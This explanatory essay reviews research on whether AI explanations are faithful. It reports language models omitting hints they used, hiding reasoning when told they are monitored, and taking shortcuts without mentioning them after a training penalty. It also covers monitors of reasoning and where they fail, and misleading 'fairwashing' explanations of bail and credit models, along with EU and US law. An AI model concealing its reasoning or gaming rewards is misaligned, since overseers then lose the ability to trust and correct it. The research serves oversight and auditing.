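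Larger models did somewhat better in an April 2025 study by the AI developer Anthropic. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often invented arguments for those answers.

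Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025. The hints were a tag marking an answer as verified, or a remark that a usually correct user believed it, and they always pointed to a wrong answer. Here are six of the models:

| Model | Mentioned the hint | Mentioned it when told that someone was monitoring the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
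| Claude Opus 4 | 7.0% | 15.0% |
| Grok 4 | 21.4% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32.3% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.5% | 48.0% |
| *All 11 models* | 20.7% | 21.8% |

These numbers aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because Mehta counted all trials, including those in which the model didn't use the hint. A model that solves the question without the hint need not mention it, so GPT-5.2's 2.0% may be less alarming than it looks.

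When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hint and chosen not to report it. But the hint was still in the conversation when Mehta asked, so a model could have found it then. Because the reply is a justification written after the answer, it can't establish what the model noticed earlier.

When the models were told to report any hint before answering, they did so every time, but they also reported one 68.2% of the time in a control test without hints. Mehta's software searched for words such as "hint", so it may have counted a reply like "I see no hints" as a report, which would inflate both figures. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points.

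OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026). In one test, the model shortened its reasoning just because the researchers told it they were monitoring it.

### Does leaving out the hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

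Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation may be incomplete without being unfaithful if it leaves out a hint the model used. A short text, they say, can't list everything that influenced a large network. They tested whether reasoning that didn't mention the hint still influenced the answer. One test replaced the whole text with three dots. Another trained the model to forget a single step and checked whether its answer changed. In the second test, at least half of the texts they could evaluate from one of the Llama models contained a step that affected the answer. They also found that part of the hint's effect on the answer passed through the written reasoning, even when the text didn't mention the hint.

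Larger models provide similar evidence. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The model took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and fewer when they added such remarks, so the text did influence what the model did next.

But a text can influence the answer and still mislead its reader. Suppose the professor's remark leads a model to write a bad argument for "B", and the argument leads it to answer "B". The argument then contributes to the answer, but an auditor who reads it won't find out about the professor's remark. If a faithful explanation has to name what determined the output, this one isn't faithful. Zaman and Srivastava have shown that such reasoning can influence the answer, but not that it is a sufficient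 explanation.

They also let the models try again. If c out of n reasoning texts mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k texts includes at least one of them is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. With the professor's remark, this chance came close to 90% for one model at k = 16. It stayed below 50% for the other two, and more attempts hardly helped with the squares or the tag. The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that mentions the hint only 10% of the time would reach about 81% in 16 attempts. Most users read one explanation. An auditor, however, can ask repeatedly. If Ge and colleagues' model named the trigger 17% of the time, independently on each attempt, five justifications would include the trigger at least once in 61% of cases.

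Repeated questions don't help if the model never writes the relevant thought down. Anthropic developed a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences, and used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It declined to blackmail him and gave an ethical reason. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but the tool's translation described the scenario as constructed. According to The Decoder, the tool found such suspicions more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in most of these the model rarely expressed them. The tool's sentences also need checking, because Anthropic trained it to produce text from which a second network could reconstruct the internal activity, and such text may not describe that activity correctly.

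### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's October 2026 account of its safety work on that model, describes an accident in which training made a model's reasoning less informative. In an earlier training run, a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, had accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

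Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details from Google's full safety report. The training run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

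If the signs in the solutions are proportional to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. This drop of about 10% is much smaller than the 61% drop in the vocabulary, so the model apparently still mentioned most shortcuts but wrote less about them. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

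A simplified version of the reward shows how this can happen:

R(y) − λ·D(c)

R(y) is the reward for the answer, D(c) measures how much the reasoning discusses shortcuts, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model can lower D(c) by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it. If the shortcut still earns a high R(y), the model gets more total reward by using it without mentioning it. Heo and colleagues deliberately used the same kind of sum to train image networks for both accuracy and a chosen heat map.

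OpenAI had found a similar effect in *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025). When the reward included a monitor of the models' reasoning, moderate training produced more capable and better-behaved models, but with too much training they learned to hide their intentions and continued to cheat. Google now avoids training against its monitors, according to passages quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of the safety report.

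A penalty on justifications would be even less useful for correcting behaviour. The model writes the justification e after the answer y, so it can lower the penalty by writing more acceptable justifications without changing its answers. Training may still change the answers indirectly, because the model uses the same weights for both, but the penalty doesn't specifically encourage that.

Training can also make a model's explanations more honest if it rewards the model for admitting what influenced its answers. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2025), first taught a model to acknowledge when a hint had influenced it. They then trained it on tasks where new kinds of hint pointed to a wrong answer that would be rewarded. Afterwards, 6% of the model's responses took a shortcut without revealing it in the reasoning, compared with 88% for a model that skipped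 the first step and 99% for one first trained to resist hints.

The first step didn't stop the cheating. Siegel and Turpin explain in *Beyond the Black Box* that all the models learned to take the shortcuts, but only those with the extra training admitted it. The method reveals the fault, but the developer still has to fix it. If later training penalised these admissions, as in Google's accident, the model might learn to hide its shortcuts again.

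### How useful the text still is

Despite these omissions, written reasoning often reveals things that a model's actions don't. In *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. This could catch cheating far more effectively than watching only o3-mini's actions and outputs. Google also considers monitoring a model's reasoning one of its most effective techniques, thezvi notes. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an investigation. He said it would have been much harder without the transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae.

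Tests with hints may understate how useful a model's reasoning is for monitoring it on long or hard tasks. A model can follow a hint to answer "B" without writing anything down, but on a long programming task it may need the text to keep track of its plan, so hiding the plan can hurt its performance. Thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but that it performs worse on hard tasks when it does so. A model can leave its plan out of a justification without this effect, because it has already finished the task.

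However, more text doesn't always help the monitor. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, possibly because the reasoning made the actions sound acceptable. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the result or give the number of records, so the effect's generality is hard to judge. A cautious developer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate whenever either run raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

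A model's justifications are most useful for suggesting which words or symbols to test. If its explanation for labelling a film review positive includes "##", an auditor can delete the symbol and run the model again. If the label changes to negative, she has evidence from the model's behaviour, without relying on its explanation. She can then add the symbol to other negative reviews to find out whether it works as a trigger there too. If the explanation includes only "unflinchingly", deleting that word will probably leave the label unchanged. That shows the stated reason is false, but the auditor still has to find what caused the label.

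## A bail model with misleading explanations: effects on people and on legal duties

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a bail model that used race and gender, then asked law students whether they would deploy it. Of those who saw the model's own rules, 9.1% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw a summary that left out race and gender but matched the model's outputs in 98.2% of cases.

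### One model and four rule lists

The data described about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Defendants counted as risky if they fled or committed a new crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students, all with some knowledge of bail decisions, which of the 37 features a model should use and which it should leave out. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

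The researchers then built a model that the students were likely to reject, a list of if-then rules that used race and gender but neither of the two features the students wanted. It was correct on 83.3% of the test cases. They also produced three explanations, each a rule list that imitated the model's outputs using different features. In the next step, 41 of the 47 students each saw one randomly chosen explanation and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

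| What the student saw | Names race and gender | Names jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The effect of leaving out race and gender is much too large to attribute to chance. The percentages correspond to roughly 15 of 19 students trusting the model when the list omitted race and gender, compared with 2 of 21 when it named them. The instructions for every student included a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

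The remaining six students could explore several explanations, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. This result is encouraging, but the group was very small, and the software's answers were accurate.

### How two accurate summaries can give different reasons

If two columns are always equal, a summary can replace one with the other and still match the model perfectly, as in the table with x₁ and x₃. Lakkaraju and Bastani use the same kind of example in a proof. Real features are rarely identical, but a summary can reach 98% agreement with the model without a perfect substitute.

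Suppose race changes the model's answer for a share d of defendants, and a summary without race is wrong about a share e of them. If it is right about everyone else, it agrees with the model in a share

1 − d·e

of all cases. If race matters for 20% of defendants, and features such as the postcode reveal race well enough that the summary is wrong about only a tenth of them, the agreement is 98%. It is also 98% if race matters for 4% and the summary simply guesses for those people. In that case no correlation is needed, and among 32,000 defendants race would still decide the outcome for 1,280.

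Lakkaraju and Bastani also give a general condition. Let a be the error of the best unrestricted summary, r the error of the best model that imitates the original without the objectionable features, and s the accuracy lost by turning that imitation into an acceptable rule list. An acceptable-looking list exists whose error is at most

a + 2r + s

The error bound includes r twice because the proof goes from the original model to the imitation and back. With a = 1%, r = 1% and s = 0.5%, the error is at most 3.5%. A user who accepts any summary that is at least 95% accurate would therefore accept this one.

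### Readers of film reviews and exam questions

The law students could not observe the bail model's decisions, but participants in *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) were given material they could check themselves. The researchers recruited 200 people online and excluded those who answered too fast or always gave the same answer, which left 140 people and 3,500 answers. Each participant read 25 film reviews, each with a label (positive or negative) and highlighted words that supposedly explained it. They then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the label was correct.

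The paper describes the altered condition inconsistently, but its example shows the same review with the opposite label and highlighting that supports that label. Average agreement was 3.74 for the truthful versions and 3.58 for the altered ones. The difference was statistically significant but very small, given that participants could see the whole review.

Language models can write arguments for wrong answers, not just highlight words. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested this on 205 people from a US university and an online work platform. Each person saw 40 exam questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. A Llama model wrote the explanations, which varied in reasoning, evidence, tone and layout.

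| Answers included | Trust when the AI was wrong | Trust when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Participant relied on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

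The paper emphasises the first row, where trust was nearly identical. That row covers about 65% of the answers and leaves out people who said they relied on what they already knew, who were better at noticing errors. Across all tasks, trust was 0.37 points higher when the AI was right. People therefore noticed errors to some extent, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They tended to trust explanations most when these had citations or statistics and a neutral tone.

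Fan and colleagues name three especially vulnerable groups: people with less formal education, people aged 18 to 24, and people who already trusted AI a lot. Trust was only 0.19 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones in the first group, and 0.14 points lower in the second. But in the third group it fell by 1.17 points, the largest drop of any level of initial trust. Even so, these people's trust started so high that they still trusted wrong answers more than the others did.

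Some of the explanations had a plain style, so the study offers evidence of how writing style affects trust. In most subjects, for example, people trusted explanations that used flattery or emotional appeals less than those with a neutral tone. But every answer came with an explanation, so the study can't show how much people would have trusted the wrong answers without one.

### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

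In these experiments, somebody deliberately made the explanation misleading. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a company often doesn't need to do this. They distinguish cooperative situations, such as a developer looking for faults in her own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. The customer needs a true explanation to contest the decision, but the bank would prefer an explanation that is hard to contest.

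They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank can choose among several defensible ones. The bank picks the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. Models that give nearly the same answers can have different explanations. On a diabetes dataset, for example, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP gave different explanations for a prediction they shared.

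Explanations of the form "you would have received the loan if..." leave the explainer even more choice. For a common type of model trained on the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for each person. Suppose an applicant would have got the loan with either 5,000 more in income or an address in another district. A bank worried about a discrimination claim will mention the income, and the applicant has no grounds for calling this explanation false.

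A regulator could reduce this freedom by prescribing one explanation method, its settings and its reference data. But the bank would still choose the model, and Bordt and colleagues doubt an examiner could show that one accurate model was less appropriate than another.

### Fair-looking substitutes for unfair models

A company can also search systematically for the explanation that suits it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that looks for short rule lists c that minimise

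(1 − β)·(disagreement with the model) + β·(unfairness of c) + λ·(number of rules)

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes, β sets how much it counts, and λ penalises long lists. The program produces many lists, and the company shows the most convenient one. The researchers chose the list that agreed best with the model among those that were at most half as unfair:

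| Dataset | Groups compared | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the rule list | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica | Racial groups | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

Publishing the second list would be risky because it is wrong about a quarter of the decisions it is supposed to explain, and people could discover this by comparing their cases.

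Explaining one decision at a time is safer for the company. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women whom the income model had put in the unfavourable class, and for whom it treated similar men and women differently. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave her the same result but had no gap in results between the men and women most like her.

### Why one customer can't detect a false reason

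In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare an online service to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their white shoes. The service makes its decision using a protected feature, such as age. It then builds a second model that ignores age but gives the customer the same answer, and uses that model to explain the decision. Suitable models are easy to find because, for any customer, exactly half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore the protected features give the required answer. The customer can confirm that she has white shoes and was turned away, but not whether the bouncer lets in other people with white shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a customer can't detect the lie from a single explanation.

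Two decisions can expose an explanation that hides a bail model's use of protected features. If two people differ only in those features but get different answers, a model that ignores the features can't have produced both. Schneider and colleagues prove a similar result for explanations that always omit certain words.

To find out how often such pairs turn up, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the German Credit data. They took real profiles and replaced employment, sex and marital status, age and foreign status with another person's values. The answer changed in 4.25% of cases when they replaced all four, and in 0.27% to 2.27% when they replaced only one. If 4.25% of pairs reveal a conflict, a tester who replaces all four needs 107 pairs to be 99% confident of finding one. Le Merrer and Trédan report that 160 are needed, but that many would give 99.9% confidence. One customer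 can't submit anywhere near 107 pairs, and a service could block anyone who tried. An organisation could manage it, though, and would need fewer pairs if the service discriminated more heavily. Associations already test real clubs by sending people who differ only in the feature in question.

### What the law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives some people a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring is one of the high-risk uses, according to Slaughter and May's *AI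 Act changes*. Article 86 doesn't prescribe a method for producing the explanation or give the person a way to check it.

It isn't clear whether a rejected applicant can use this right in late 2026. The original start date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that an amendment setting fixed delays for high-risk systems took effect on 27 July. For uses such as credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is outside that chapter, which suggests that it already applies. But Section 1 defines which systems are high-risk, so a bank could argue that the right has no effect until that section applies.

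Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides one for automated decisions. Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the EU Court of Justice would have to settle what the GDPR requires. The court partly did so in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian customer had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the company must explain, in an intelligible way, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. If the company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The 2026 amendment changed the AI Act and two product-safety laws, but not the GDPR.

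The words "actually applied" rule out an invented reason, and because the details can be shown to a court, somebody other than the company can check them. However, the court also said that a formula would not be intelligible enough, and that telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A bank with more than 100 true statements of this kind could still choose the most convenient one.

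US law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, as they stood in 2025, an applicant who is refused credit has a right to the specific principal reasons. The official commentary requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, so a lender that gave a false reason would break this rule.

But the commentary doesn't require any one method of selecting the reasons from a credit score. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed or among all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. People who barely passed average 25 and 32, so the main reason is income. All applicants average 22 and 38, so the main reason is credit history. The rule allows the lender to give either answer, which is the kind of choice that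 Bordt and colleagues describe.

### Testing the decisions instead

To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, an examiner must be able to query the model. Bordt and colleagues point out that she could then ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly, using data and fairness measures she chooses. Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that give auditors access to the model, because access makes deception much easier to detect.

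In the *Fairwashing* experiment, the rule list reduced the apparent gap between men and women from 0.13 to 0.058, but the model's decisions stayed the same. Anyone with those decisions and each person's sex could have calculated the 0.13. A sample of 200 men and 200 women would be enough to detect the gap. If about a quarter of each group got the favourable result, a gap of 0.13 would be three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce.

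Outcome tests can also miss discrimination. Comparing pairs of applicants who differ only in race won't expose a model that uses district as a substitute for race, because both applicants have the same district. Comparing the groups' outcomes would reveal the gap, but the bank may have a legitimate reason for it, such as a difference in income. To check this, the auditor also needs the applicants' other features. She should use records of real decisions where possible, since a dishonest owner can treat artificial test profiles differently from real applicants, as in the COMPAS experiment.

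She also needs to know people's race or ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive data. The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, now lets organisations that use high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary. Previously, only the providers of those systems could do this. The amendment lets companies test themselves, but it doesn't give a customer or an outside researcher access to the data.

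Customers can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the AI Act, and the authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system poses a risk. But a person needs grounds to suspect a violation before complaining. If customers react to a convincing explanation as the law students did, few will suspect a violation, so an authority that relies on complaints may never test the model.

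A comparison of group outcomes doesn't help a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. An explanation can still be useful to them if it makes a claim that somebody can test. If the bank says that 5,000 more in income would have been enough for approval, an examiner can change the income figure and run the model again. A regulator could also require the bank to approve the applicant if they return with the higher income. The applicant would then benefit from the explanation even if the bank had chosen it for its own reasons.
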